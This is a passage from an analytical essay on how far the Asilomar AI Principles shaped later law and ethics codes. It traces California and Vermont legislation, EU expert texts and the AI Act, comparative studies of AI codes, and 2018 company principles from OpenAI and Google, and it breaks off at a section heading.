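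Legislators dropped the reference, apparently through amendments of 16 May 2019 that removed the commission and the definition with it. Staff had warned that several bills proposed overlapping commissions, so legislators may have wanted one fewer. But the final version, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence* (2019), directed the Department of Technology to adopt guidelines on "the ethical use of artificial intelligence to benefit the public good". That clause was an obvious place to mention the Principles, and the drafters left them out. LegiScan's *Votes* shows that the bill then passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 79–0. Newsom vetoed it, saying in *AB 594 Veto Message* (2019) that the Department of Technology and a new commission on work were already studying AI and that legislation was "not necessary".

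California's legislators passed AB 594 without a single no vote, and that bill would have given a state department a task and a deadline. The unanimous vote for the 2018 resolution is weaker evidence of conviction, because the resolution required nobody to do anything.

The Little Hoover Commission, a state body that reviews how California's government works, mentioned the Principles in a November 2018 report on AI. In the passage quoted in the AB 594 analysis, the commission relied on the signatures of 1,200 researchers rather than on the Legislature's vote.

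In May 2023 a proposed joint resolution, AJR 6, used the Principles to support a demand for government action. Its text, reproduced by CalMatters (2023), quotes Principle 20 on planning for advanced AI with commensurate care, states that this "is not happening", and urges the US government to impose the training pause that FLI had requested in its open letter that March. Much of the wording comes from that letter. AJR 6 was referred to the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which never voted on it. Three months later the Assembly voted 74–0 for ACR 96, which includes the same Principle 20 but makes no such demand. Members could consistently support ACR 96 and not AJR 6, because a moratorium goes well beyond what Principle 20 requires.

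In 2025, staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited ACR 215 in the same background paragraph for two bills. The committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) concerns SB 813, which would shield developers from certain injury claims if a private body had certified their AI. Its *Artificial intelligence* (2025) concerns AB 316, which would stop defendants from arguing that an AI system had caused the harm autonomously. SB 813 would narrow developers' liability while AB 316 would preserve it, so the shared paragraph does little to help a senator choose between them.

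The paragraph also misquotes the Principles. Staff wrote that a "key admonition" was that people should "recognize that [AI's] risks are potentially catastrophic or existential", but no principle contains those words. Principle 21 comes closest, but it calls for planning and mitigation, not just recognition. Principle 9, on the responsibility of designers and builders, would have suited AB 316 much better, but staff did not use it.

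Staff analyses of AI bills do not always cite ACR 215, however. A week after its AB 316 hearing, the California Senate Judiciary Committee considered AB 1405, on the registration of AI auditors. The staff analysis of that bill, also titled *Artificial intelligence* (2025), omits the paragraph on ACR 215, which suggests that staff thought the resolution relevant to liability for harm but not to auditing.

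### Whether the vote prepared legislators

A defender of ACR 215 could grant all this and argue that the resolution mainly influenced legislators. Kiley wanted his colleagues to start thinking about AI, and in 2019 they introduced many AI bills. Kiley proposed minimum standards for the state's own use of AI, and he and four other members sponsored AB 976, which would have created a commission on AI in government services. All five sponsors listed in LegiScan's *CA AB976* (2019) had also sponsored ACR 215.

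That overlap is weak evidence, because with 73 sponsors in a house of 80, five members picked at random would all be sponsors about 62% of the time. Interest in AI was also already growing when Kiley introduced his resolution. The Little Hoover Commission held its first hearing on AI in January 2018, and on 6 March Kiley's committee held a joint hearing with another Assembly committee. The agenda, in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Identifying the promises and challenges of artificial intelligence* (2018), lists Kiley and nine later co-authors of ACR 215 on the privacy committee alone. The resolution was meant to create interest in AI, but it was at least partly a result of interest that already existed.

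Legislators can also learn from researchers directly, without a resolution. The agenda in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) shows that the committee invited Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known signatories, to a May 2025 panel on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Principle 3 recommends this kind of exchange between researchers and policymakers.

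The sceptical view therefore fits the record better. None of the bills associated with ACR 215 included a legal duty drawn from the Principles in its final text. The resolution did have a small effect, since it gave staff a precedent that they could cite in a sentence and were still citing seven years later.

### Bills that impose duties

Opposition is a rough guide to how much a measure would burden someone. The 23 principles cover almost every activity of an AI company, yet no one registered opposition to them in 2023. The California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet both opposed AB 316, which would remove only one legal defence that no defendant had yet used successfully.

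SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the most powerful models, would have required much more of developers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes an early version that covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to certify under penalty of perjury that it could exclude certain dangerous capabilities, or adopt safeguards, including the ability to shut the model down completely. The penalty for a first violation could reach 10% of the model's development cost. A coalition of industry associations opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it.

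California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is milder but does bind developers of frontier AI. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they must publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These duties come from the statute's own definitions and deadlines, so they would be the same without the Asilomar Principles. Principle 7 addresses a similar problem, stating that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm, but it does not specify who must explain, to whom or by when.

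## Citations by other governments and international bodies

California's legislature voted in 2018 to endorse the Asilomar AI Principles, and no other government seems to have done the same. Official bodies elsewhere have mentioned the principles or borrowed from them. These uses differ considerably in weight, so a five-step scale helps to distinguish them.

| Step | What it takes to reach it |
|---|---|
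| Listed | The Principles appear in a catalogue of codes, without comment |
| Cited | The writers mention the Principles in an argument or a survey of the field |
| Used as a source | The writers of a new text take over wording or content from the Principles |
| Formally endorsed | A body with the power to decide adopts the Principles as its own position |
| Turned into a binding rule | Lawmakers oblige somebody to do what one of the Principles recommends, and took the idea from there |

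A higher step means a more formal commitment, but not necessarily a greater effect. California reached the fourth step with a non-binding resolution. An adviser who copies one sentence into a new code without acknowledgement reaches only the third step, but may change what later drafters write.

A later document belongs on the scale only if it names the Principles or shares wording with them that is hard to explain otherwise. Other resemblances could come from the older reports that the Principles drew on.

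### The European Group on Ethics

The European Union is the most likely place to find that the Principles influenced binding law, because its advisers produced several ethics texts in quick succession and its legislators then passed a statute. The earliest text is the *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018), which came from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies. The group's 15 members advise the European Commission, but according to a notice at the front of the statement, their views should not be taken as the Commission's official position.

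The group called existing work on AI ethics a "patchwork of disparate initiatives" and wanted the EU to lead a process towards a common international framework. It described FLI's project as "one of the leading initiatives" for responsible AI, and said the 23 Principles had been signed by hundreds of stakeholders, mostly scientists, AI researchers and industry.

The citation is favorable but careless. Neither the European group nor California's drafters seem to have looked closely at the list of signatories. The European group understated their number, which had passed 1,500 more than a year before the group finished its statement. California's drafters overstated the signatories' standing, since FLI listed about two thirds of them only as "Other Endorsers".

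On the next page the group warned that the debate could exclude wider interests if "certain regions, disciplines, demographics or industry actors" dominated it. The warning does not mention FLI, but it fits the group's description of the signatories fairly well.

The group then proposed nine principles of its own, from human dignity to sustainability. It said they were based on the values in the EU Treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, but a comparison of the wording suggests that the Asilomar text also contributed to them.

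| Asilomar AI Principles | European Group on Ethics |
|---|---|
| Humans should "choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" (Principle 16) | People must remain free to "choose whether, when and how to delegate decisions and actions" to technologies (autonomy) |
| Power over advanced AI should improve, not subvert, the "civic processes on which the health of society depends" (Principle 17) | Digital technologies should improve the "civic processes on which our democratic societies depend" (democracy) |
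| Highly autonomous systems should be designed so that their goals and behaviours "align with human values" (Principle 10) | Developers should design systems whose effects "align with a plurality of fundamental human values" (responsibility) |

The sentences about delegation are very close. Those about civic processes share an unusual phrase, and the group also used the word "subverted" in the same paragraph. The third pair is weaker evidence, since many people were writing about aligning AI with human values by 2018. The group certainly knew the Principles, because it gave their web address in a footnote, and direct borrowing is the simpler explanation, though both texts may have drawn on an older text. The statement therefore belongs on the third step for a few phrases, although the group acknowledged only a second-step use.

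The borrowed phrases come from the less contentious part of the Asilomar text. None of the group's nine principles deals with superintelligence, recursive self-improvement or racing between developers. The group was firmer than FLI on weapons. It reported a broad consensus that "meaningful human control" is essential for moral responsibility, a requirement that would restrict the weapons themselves, whereas FLI objected in Principle 18 only to an arms race in them.

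### AI4People and the five principles

AI4People was a European forum on the social impact of AI, launched in February 2018. Its scientific committee of 12 experts, chaired by the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, set out to give European policymakers concrete recommendations. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) merged six existing sets of principles instead of adding another, and listed the Asilomar AI Principles first among the six.

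The other five lists were the Montreal Declaration, the general principles of the engineers' association IEEE, the nine principles of the European Group on Ethics, a five-point code from a UK House of Lords committee, and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, an organisation of companies, academics and civil society groups. The six lists contained 47 principles in total. The committee sorted these under the four headings of medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. It added a fifth, "explicability", meaning that people can understand how an AI system works and hold somebody responsible for it.

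This is the clearest use of the Principles as a source in the whole European sequence. Floridi and his co-authors named the text, quoted from it and found something in it for each of their five headings:

- Under beneficence they cited the "common good", the heading of Principle 23.
- Under non-maleficence they cited the warnings about an arms race and recursive self-improvement.
- Under autonomy they quoted Principle 16, on delegating decisions.
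- Under justice they cited the principles on shared benefit and shared prosperity.
- Under explicability they cited the calls for transparency.

The Asilomar text was the largest source of the 47 principles compared in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019), supplying 18 of them, or 38%. FLI's list has 23 principles, but the paper left out the five headed "Research Issues", as a footnote explains. The European Group on Ethics supplied nine, the House of Lords five, the Partnership on AI three, and two other lists 12 between them.

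They omitted the research issues on the grounds that these concern the practicalities of AI development in academia and industry. This is fair for Principle 4, on research culture. It is much less convincing for Principle 5, that developers should not cut corners on safety to win a race, because doing so could harm people who have no part in AI development. Race avoidance dropped out of the European sequence here, apparently because FLI had listed it under the wrong heading.

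Merging the principles under broader headings changed their meaning. Principle 23, which restricts the development of superintelligence, became one of several statements under beneficence that AI in general should do good. Principle 22, which requires strict safety and control measures for systems that improve themselves, was grouped with the protection of personal data under non-maleficence. A government could therefore take non-maleficence seriously without considering self-improving systems. The committee's 20 recommendations include an EU oversight agency, auditing, a redress mechanism and an "AI ombudsperson", but none concerns superintelligence or recursive self-improvement.

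Bill Hibbard refused to sign the Principles because they required transparency in only two situations. Floridi and colleagues later counted the Principles among six texts that call for people to understand AI's decisions and hold someone to account for them. Their summary makes the Principles' position on transparency look broader than Hibbard found it.

According to Floridi and Cowls's table comparing the six documents, the House of Lords code, the European Group's statement and the Montreal Declaration each cover all five principles, so every principle would have had support from at least three documents even without the Asilomar text. Four of the five principles came from medical ethics, and the committee used the AI codes to show that these existing categories also fitted AI.

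A defender of the Principles could reply that this test starts too late. If the later lists had already absorbed ideas from Asilomar, removing the original in November 2018 would not remove its effect. The phrases in the European Group's statement give this reply only limited support, because dignity, privacy and the rule of law were in the EU Charter long before the Asilomar meeting.

The same phrases also complicate the committee's own argument. Floridi and colleagues found the overlap among the six lists "impressive and reassuring", but overlap is much less reassuring when one group has read another's list than when groups reach the same view independently.

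Asilomar Principle 14 and a tenet of the Partnership on AI share the words "benefit and empower as many people as possible". The Partnership published its tenets in September 2016, about four months before the Asilomar conference, so FLI's drafters probably took the phrase from there. If so, the two documents are not independent endorsements of sharing the benefits of AI.

Floridi and Cowls noted in 2019 that the six lists of principles they compared often use similar terms for different things, and that all six came from global initiatives or western liberal democracies. They thought their framework would benefit from including regions missing from their sample, especially China. The overlap between the lists is therefore not evidence of how governments in Asia regarded the Principles.

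### From the expert group's guidelines to the AI Act

The European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018. The group published draft ethics guidelines on 18 December 2018, about three weeks after the AI4People article appeared, and the final version on 8 April 2019. Floridi and Cowls wrote that the guidelines "largely adopted" their framework.

Floridi had a personal interest in this claim because, as the article discloses, he had chaired AI4People and was a member of the expert group. The guidelines largely support his claim. The four ethical principles in the final version are respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. "Explicability" is a rare word in English, so its appearance in both texts within five months is unlikely to be a coincidence.

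The guidelines contain no comparable word that can be traced to Asilomar. Their four principles could have come from the AI4People framework even if that framework had been written without knowledge of FLI. The AI4People article of November 2018, which names and quotes the Asilomar Principles, is therefore the last text in the sequence in which a reader can identify them.

BIICL traced requirements in the EU's AI Act of 2024 to the expert group's guidelines. The Act's introductory recitals refer to the guidelines and restate the group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The recitals explain the law and do not impose duties by themselves, but several of the seven requirements have counterparts in binding articles.

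Principle 16 has the strongest claim to have influenced EU policy, but even that claim is weak. The principle, which FLI published in January 2017, is that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions. The European Group on Ethics wrote nearly the same thing in March 2018. In November 2018, Floridi and colleagues quoted Principle 16 and built on it a "decide-to-delegate" model, in which people decide which decisions to hand over and can always take them back. The EU expert group's 2019 guidelines require "human agency and oversight". Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to disregard a system's output or stop it.

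Each text in this series resembles the one before it, but the first and last have little in common. Principle 16 leaves the choice to "humans" in general, while Article 14 of the AI Act gives suppliers of a defined class of products a duty that a regulator can enforce. Human oversight was also familiar from aviation and from the debate over weapons, to which the European Group traced "meaningful human control". There were plenty of reasons to require oversight in the Act without Principle 16, so the Act does not belong on any step of the scale.

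Members of the expert group could have brought Asilomar ideas into its discussions even where the documents show no influence. The 52 members included Francesca Rossi of IBM, who had signed the Principles and was one of Floridi's co-authors, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI. Both were well placed to argue for the longer-term principles and may have done so, but the group's four principles do not mention longer-term issues.

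Floridi and Cowls also wrote that the EU guidelines influenced the Recommendation on AI that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019, and that this reached 42 countries. This does not show that the Asilomar AI Principles reached 42 governments, because that would require influence at every step, and nothing identifiable from the Principles remained to pass from AI4People to the guidelines. Their table does show that the OECD text covers all five principles, but coverage is a looser relation than influence. Any text that favours doing good, avoiding harm, human choice, fairness and openness would cover all five, whatever its drafters had read.

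### The House of Lords code

In April 2018 the UK House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence proposed five principles for a national AI code. The first is that AI should be developed "for the common good and benefit of humanity". Asilomar Principle 23, headed "Common Good", would allow superintelligence only "for the benefit of all humanity". The wording is similar, but both phrases are generic enough that they could have been written independently. They also differ in scope, since the Lords' principle covers all AI.

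Elsewhere the code departs from the Asilomar text. The Lords wanted citizens to have the education to flourish alongside AI, which none of the 23 principles addresses. They also wrote that AI should never have "the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". This outright prohibition covers deception as well as weapons and is far stricter than Principle 18.

The code's five sentences name no earlier code, and their wording can be explained without one. The code is therefore evidence that British legislators shared some of FLI's concerns fifteen months after Asilomar, but not evidence of uptake. AI4People used the two texts as separate sources for its merged principles, and readers who see them there side by side under the same headings could easily assume a closer relationship.

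### Vermont

Anthony Aguirre, one of FLI's founders, presented the Principles to a committee of the Vermont House of Representatives on 28 April 2021. On 24 May 2022, the governor approved the Vermont Legislature's *An act relating to the use and oversight of artificial intelligence* (2022). The official summary, the Vermont Legislature's *Act No. 132 (H.410)* (2022), describes a new Division of Artificial Intelligence within the state's Agency of Digital Services. The act also created an advisory council and provided for a code of ethics.

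The bill came out of the work of the Vermont Artificial Intelligence Task Force, although the order of events suggests that the Principles led to a code. Its lead sponsor, Representative Brian Cina, said that it addressed many of the task force's recommendations, according to *AI Bill moves to VT Senate*, a press release from VPIRG, a public interest group that supported the bill. The task force worked from 2018 to 2020, so it had finished before Aguirre spoke. Cina also mentioned a year of testimony, and Aguirre's presentation can have been only part of that.

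The Vermont Legislature requires the new division to propose "a State code of ethics for artificial intelligence in State government" and to update it every year. The clause does not specify a model for the code or its contents, so officials may use the Principles or ignore them. The yearly update is a sensible provision that FLI's own text lacks.

FLI did affect the act by a different route. Representative Lucy Rogers asked it for comments on a draft, and two members of its policy staff replied with a memorandum in January 2022. *Comments on Draft 1.4* (Brown and Gutierrez, 2022) goes through the bill by page and line and supplies clauses that legislators could paste in, but it does not mention the Principles.

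The draft already required an inventory of the automated decision systems that state agencies use, and the memorandum proposed adding an entry on "any potential liabilities or negative externalities that the State of Vermont would incur". The current law requires the division to review whether there are "any potential liabilities or risks that the State of Vermont could" incur. The wording is too similar to be a coincidence. The legislators replaced "negative externalities", an economist's term for costs that fall on outsiders, with "risks", which is plainer but has a somewhat different meaning.

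Brown and Gutierrez also wanted agencies to disclose whether a system's decisions involve a conflict of interest. They explained that a system can decide badly because it follows a third party's goals, and that agencies should reveal "whose goals their technology are aligned with". A third proposal concerned the recommendations of national advisory bodies on AI and how they apply to Vermont. The enacted text closely follows both suggestions, and the Vermont Legislature made the advisory council responsible for dealing with national bodies.

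The clause on conflicts of interest seems to be the closest any Asilomar idea has come to a legal duty. Principle 10, on aligning highly autonomous systems with human values, is much too general for a statute. Brown and Gutierrez turned a small part of the idea into a question an official can answer about a particular piece of software, namely whether it serves only the agency or somebody else as well. Few readers would recognise value alignment in an inventory of government software, and FLI's staff had to draft new language to get it there. Vermont's legislators therefore took up FLI's advice rather than the Principles. On the scale, the 2021 presentation counts as a citation before a committee, and the act does not appear.

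### FLI's advocacy and its claim of influence

Citations of the Principles by name generally did not result from FLI's lobbying. There is no sign that FLI approached the European Group on Ethics, and the group's mistake about the number of signatories suggests that nobody from FLI checked the passage. For AI4People, a group of academics collected well-known lists for a synthesis. FLI presented the Principles directly in Vermont, but they had no effect on the provisions of the act.

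Gilgallon (2021), in *FLI April 2021 Newsletter*, reported that FLI had "actively participated" in the Commission's debate on AI governance and was preparing comments on the proposed AI Act, which the Commission had published that month. FLI had also supported the National AI Initiative Act, which the US Congress passed in December 2020. That act provided for the National AI Advisory Committee, whose recommendations Brown and Gutierrez later asked Vermont to summarise in its yearly report on AI. Gilgallon's report on this work mentions neither the Principles nor Aguirre's appearance in Vermont, which took place in the month the newsletter covers.

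The newsletter and the four-clause memorandum don't mention the Principles, which is slight evidence, but both omissions fit the same explanation. By 2021 FLI had policy staff who dealt with people drafting laws. Drafters need definitions, duties and clause numbers, which the Principles don't provide. The Principles had been more useful in 2017 and 2018, when officials were still working out which subjects belonged to AI ethics.

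FLI describes the Principles as among the most influential of their kind. That description is fair if influence means attention from other people who write ethics codes. The European Group on Ethics called FLI's project a leading initiative, and Floridi and Cowls included the Principles in a sample restricted to recent, broad and "highly reputable" documents. The Principles were also early for that sample, appearing ten months before the Montreal Declaration and more than a year before the European and British lists.

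The Asilomar Principles have not been influential if influence means changing what governments require. The expert group's 2019 guidelines have a much stronger claim, since legislators acknowledged them in the recitals of the AI Act. Even within the AI4People framework, the Principles had less effect than medical ethics, which supplied four of the five headings. The evidence of their influence in Europe is limited to a friendly mention, a few borrowed phrases and their inclusion in a synthesis that would probably have contained the same five principles without them.

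## Which of the 23 principles reappeared in later codes

Few official bodies named the Asilomar AI Principles, but the ideas in them could still spread without attribution. From 2018 onwards, several research teams compared the contents of AI codes, including the Asilomar principles. Their results show which Asilomar subjects became standard and which ones other drafters mostly omitted.

Jessica Fjeld led one of these comparisons at Harvard. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), Fjeld recalled hearing about a new set of principles "every other day" in early 2018. Some terms kept recurring, but it was hard to tell how similar the documents were, and Fjeld wanted "some kind of yardstick".

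### How researchers compare codes

A team chooses the documents, lists themes, and marks which themes occur in each document. For example, the team marks Principle 12 under privacy because it gives people control over the data they generate. Researchers call this coding, and its results depend heavily on the list of themes.

In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) compared 27 proposals, mostly by computer. They chose ten topics, gave each a list of keywords, and used word2vec to find synonyms. Word2vec represents words as lists of numbers, which are close together for words used in similar ways. A proposal counted as covering a topic if any of the topic's words appeared in it once. This method is quick and repeatable, but it can miss differences in what a word means. Zeng and colleagues noticed that "race" means competition in the Asilomar text and ethnicity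 in a trade union's code. "Self-improvement" is also ambiguous, since FLI wanted strict controls on AI systems improving themselves, while the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence asked its own members to improve themselves.

For *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 documents in five languages through link pages, Google searches and reference lists. One researcher tagged every relevant passage by hand, producing 3,457 tags, 1,180 of them about ethical principles. Two researchers then grouped those into 11 principles.

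In *Principles for AI*, Clarke (2019) compiled 50 principles from 30 texts and scored 22 of those texts, giving each a point for every principle it reflected at least modestly. The Asilomar principles scored 11, as did the codes of the Internet Society and a Japanese ministry. Google's principles scored 7, the House of Lords code 5, and the European Parliament's 2016 recommendations on robotics 16.

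Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 guidelines and found that the Asilomar principles covered 12 distinct issues, against an average of 10.5 for codes from science. FLI covered them in 646 words. The 2019 edition of the IEEE's guidelines covered 18 issues, the most of any, in more than 108,000 words.

Clarke gave the IEEE only 3 points out of 50 because he scored a few pages of general principles from an earlier edition. A low score on his scale is therefore weak evidence about a code's quality. Clarke also prepared the collection to support guidelines for businesses that use AI, and those businesses have little use for statements about research funding or superintelligence.

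The researchers disagreed about how to classify the FLI principles. Hagendorff put them under science, Clarke under joint associations, and Zeng and colleagues under academia and non-profits, whereas Blue and Hogan had called them industry-driven. Any finding about how industry codes differ from other codes depends partly on these classifications.

### Themes that most codes share

In January 2020, Fjeld and four colleagues published a comparison of 36 documents, including the Asilomar set, and sorted 47 principles into eight themes. The table gives the share of documents in which each of three teams found each theme. The headings do not match exactly across the studies.

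| Theme | Jobin and colleagues (84 documents) | Hagendorff (21) | Fjeld and colleagues (36) | Closest Asilomar principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 71% | 94% | 7, 8 |
| Fairness and justice | 81% | 81% | 100% | 14, 15 |
| Responsibility or accountability | 71% | 81% | 97% | 9 |
| Safety or avoiding harm | 71% | 71% | 81% | 6 |
| Privacy | 56% | 81% | 97% | 12, 13 |
| Human control or autonomy | 40% | 57% | 69% | 16 |

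Nearly all the closest matches come from "Ethics and Values", the middle group of the 23 principles. *Ethics of AI* (Khan, Badshah and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 27 academic studies and found much the same order, with transparency first (17 studies), then privacy, accountability and fairness. Many of those studies discussed the same codes, so the review does not independently confirm the order.

Fairness is an exception because it is common in later codes but barely present in the Asilomar principles. The words "fair", "bias" and "discrimination" do not occur in any of the 23. Hagendorff nevertheless marked fairness as present, perhaps because Principles 14 and 15 call for people to share the benefits of AI. Fjeld and colleagues found fairness in every document they read, which would probably not have happened if later drafters had taken their agenda mainly from Asilomar. Fairness also had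 other advocates from the start. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, issued seven principles in the same month as FLI, and the first is about bias.

Codes that share a theme can also disagree about what to do. Jobin and colleagues found that, for transparency, some codes called for developers to disclose their source code, while others called for non-technical explanations or information about a system's limitations. Zeng and colleagues praised FLI for treating transparency about failures separately from transparency in court, a distinction that most other drafters had missed or blurred.

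### Themes that few codes share

The longer-term principles reappeared much less often. Zeng and colleagues searched the 27 proposals for ten topics, one of which combined superintelligence with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. Most of the proposals did not cover this topic, and the researchers urged future drafters to plan for it. Their keywords for the topic were narrow. Principle 23 contains "superintelligence", but Principles 21 and 22, on existential risk and recursive self-improvement, contain none of the keywords. The search would have missed a code that warned of human extinction in other words, so the number of proposals that covered the topic may be somewhat higher than the count.

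Hagendorff went further and wrote that none of the 21 guidelines discussed existential threats or a malevolent AGI. This is wrong about the Asilomar text, because Principle 21 names existential risks. His rule was to ignore isolated mentions except in very short documents, but the Asilomar set was one of the shortest at 646 words, so the mention should have counted. He suggested that the topic was missing because people with a technical background wrote most of the guidelines, and "real" experts considered strong AI rather absurd. That explanation is also weak, because about 1,200 AI and robotics researchers had by then signed a text that raised the topic.

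Neither Jobin and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues have a category for superintelligence or catastrophic risk. Under the heading of avoiding harm, the Jobin study's footnotes cite FLI's text for "active cooperation across disciplines and stakeholders" and for the mitigation of risks. These are presumably Principles 5 and 21. Sorting them this way dropped the reference to a race from one and to catastrophe from the other, so they resemble what any careful organisation would say, much as the longer-term principles did in AI4People's synthesis.

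Weapons fall in between. Hagendorff found military uses, dual use or an arms race in seven of the 21 guidelines.

### The return of the rarer themes

The neglected subjects reappeared from 2023 in texts that do not credit the Principles. In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing whether models could copy themselves, or "self-replicate", the verb used in Principle 22. That November the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Principle 21 covers a similar subject, although the declaration does not mention superintelligence.

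Company safety frameworks are more specific. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats AI self-improvement as one of three categories of severe risk. A model reaches the highest level if it can carry out AI research without human help, for instance by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI said it would then halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards. Principle 22 calls for "strict safety and control measures" without defining them. The framework specifies a measurement, a responsible company and a consequence, but OpenAI can change all three on its own.

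Not every company included self-improvement. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites, concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological weapons. Race avoidance reappeared in an even weaker form. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to set their own limits on severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model that they could not keep within them. The agreement does not commit any company to slow down so that a competitor has no reason to cut corners.

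This return probably owes more to advances in the models than to the Principles. In 2017 self-improving AI was speculative, but by 2023 companies could test a model for the beginnings of it. The Future of Life Institute also hardened its position. Principle 23 would allow superintelligence if it served widely shared ideals. In its 2025 statement on superintelligence, the institute called for a prohibition on development until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, along with "strong public buy-in".

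Researchers have also begun to measure how much a text says about a risk, which the earlier studies mostly did not do. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) draws on an MIT project that scored more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents from 1 to 3 on each of 24 types of AI risk. Good coverage requires clear and specific references and several sentences of description. Almost every Asilomar principle is a single sentence, so the principles would score low on this scale, even on subjects that FLI raised early.

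### Two company texts of 2018

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, and Google published its AI Principles that June. Researchers from both companies had signed the Asilomar Principles, so these two documents are good places to look for Principles 5, 18 and 23.

| Asilomar AI Principles | OpenAI Charter | Google's AI Principles |
|---|---|---|
| 5: Teams should "actively cooperate" to avoid cutting corners on safety | OpenAI will "actively cooperate" with research and policy institutions, and will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI and help it instead | Google will follow best practices in safety research and share knowledge. Competitors do not come up |
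| 18: An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided | Weapons do not come up. OpenAI will avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power" | Google will not pursue technologies whose main purpose is "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" |
| 23: Superintelligence should be only for the benefit of all humanity, not one state or organisation | OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | Google will proceed where likely benefits "substantially exceed" foreseeable risks. Superintelligence does not come up |

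OpenAI went well beyond Principle 5 on racing. The Charter suggests that its promise to help a rival might apply when the rival has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would judge whether the rival shares its values and cares enough about safety, so the company could probably always find a reason to keep competing. Still, the Charter describes what OpenAI itself would do, whereas FLI asked teams in general to cooperate.

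Google's rule on weapons, which it withdrew in 2025, was stricter than Principle 18 because it covered all weapons, not only autonomous ones. It was also narrower because it applied only to Google's own work, and one company's refusal does not prevent an arms race among others. Google also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue.

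The companies differ most in the third row. OpenAI's mission is close to Principle 23, although OpenAI defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a lower bar than superintelligence. Google promised only to weigh benefits against risks, using its own judgment. A product that was very profitable and useful for some people but slightly harmful to others could pass Google's test, but would be hard to reconcile with benefiting "all humanity".

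Hagendorff's counts don't reflect any of this. He found six issues in Google's text and four in the Charter, the fewest in any of the 21 guidelines, yet the Charter is much closer to Asilomar on racing and advanced AI than Google's text is.

### Similar wording and influence

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, more than a year before the Asilomar conference, it already said that it wanted to benefit "humanity as a whole". Its mission therefore probably did not come from Principle 23, and the principle could instead have been based on OpenAI's mission.

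More likely, both texts drew on older work. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Principle 23 has the same title and nearly the same words. Anyone who had read Bostrom could have written a similar sentence without seeing FLI's list.

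Some of the same people were also involved in both texts. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of OpenAI were at Asilomar, and Ilya Sutskever signed the principles. They may have learned something there about avoiding races, or they may have brought the idea with them. The shared phrase "actively cooperate" is too ordinary to show which. Much of the vocabulary of AI ethics is just as ordinary. Jobin and colleagues cite at least half a dozen codes under which AI should benefit "humanity", including a 2015 policy from an Icelandic institute.

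A resemblance is better evidence when the wording is unusual or when several sentences match in the same order. Two codes from late 2017, both reprinted by Clarke, resemble the Asilomar principles in at least one of these ways.

UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, published ten principles in December 2017. The sixth begins with Principle 14 word for word: "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible." The next sentence repeats Principle 15, except that the prosperity created by AI should be "distributed broadly and equally" rather than "shared broadly". FLI had probably taken the wording of Principle 14 from the Partnership on AI. Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 documents and cite only those of the union, FLI and the Partnership for the phrase "as many people as possible", so a count of codes would show three endorsements of shared benefit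 that may all derive from one text.

The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for technology companies, had published its own principles two months earlier. One sentence in them refers to "use and misuse", the "implications" of these and a "responsibility and opportunity" to act. Principle 9 contains the same expressions in much the same order. The Future of Life Institute seems to have favoured the last expression, which it also used in its January 2017 article about the conference. Coincidence is possible but not very plausible.

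The companies' association weakened what it took from FLI, while the union strengthened it. FLI had described designers and builders as having a stake in the moral implications of their systems. The association reduced this to avoiding "reasonably predictable misuse", which is easier to meet. The union, which had no AI business to protect, replaced FLI's wish to avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons with a demand to ban the weapons, under the heading "Ban AI Arms Race".

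## What a signature can and cannot show

The trade association and the union that borrowed FLI's sentences gave up nothing to do so, and the people who filled in FLI's form gave up a minute or two. Economists have one well-known model of what an audience can learn from statements that require no sacrifice, and another of what it can learn from acts that do. In both, the audience wants to know something it cannot observe, which here is whether a signatory is committed, meaning willing to follow the Asilomar AI Principles even when that requires a sacrifice.

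### Free statements

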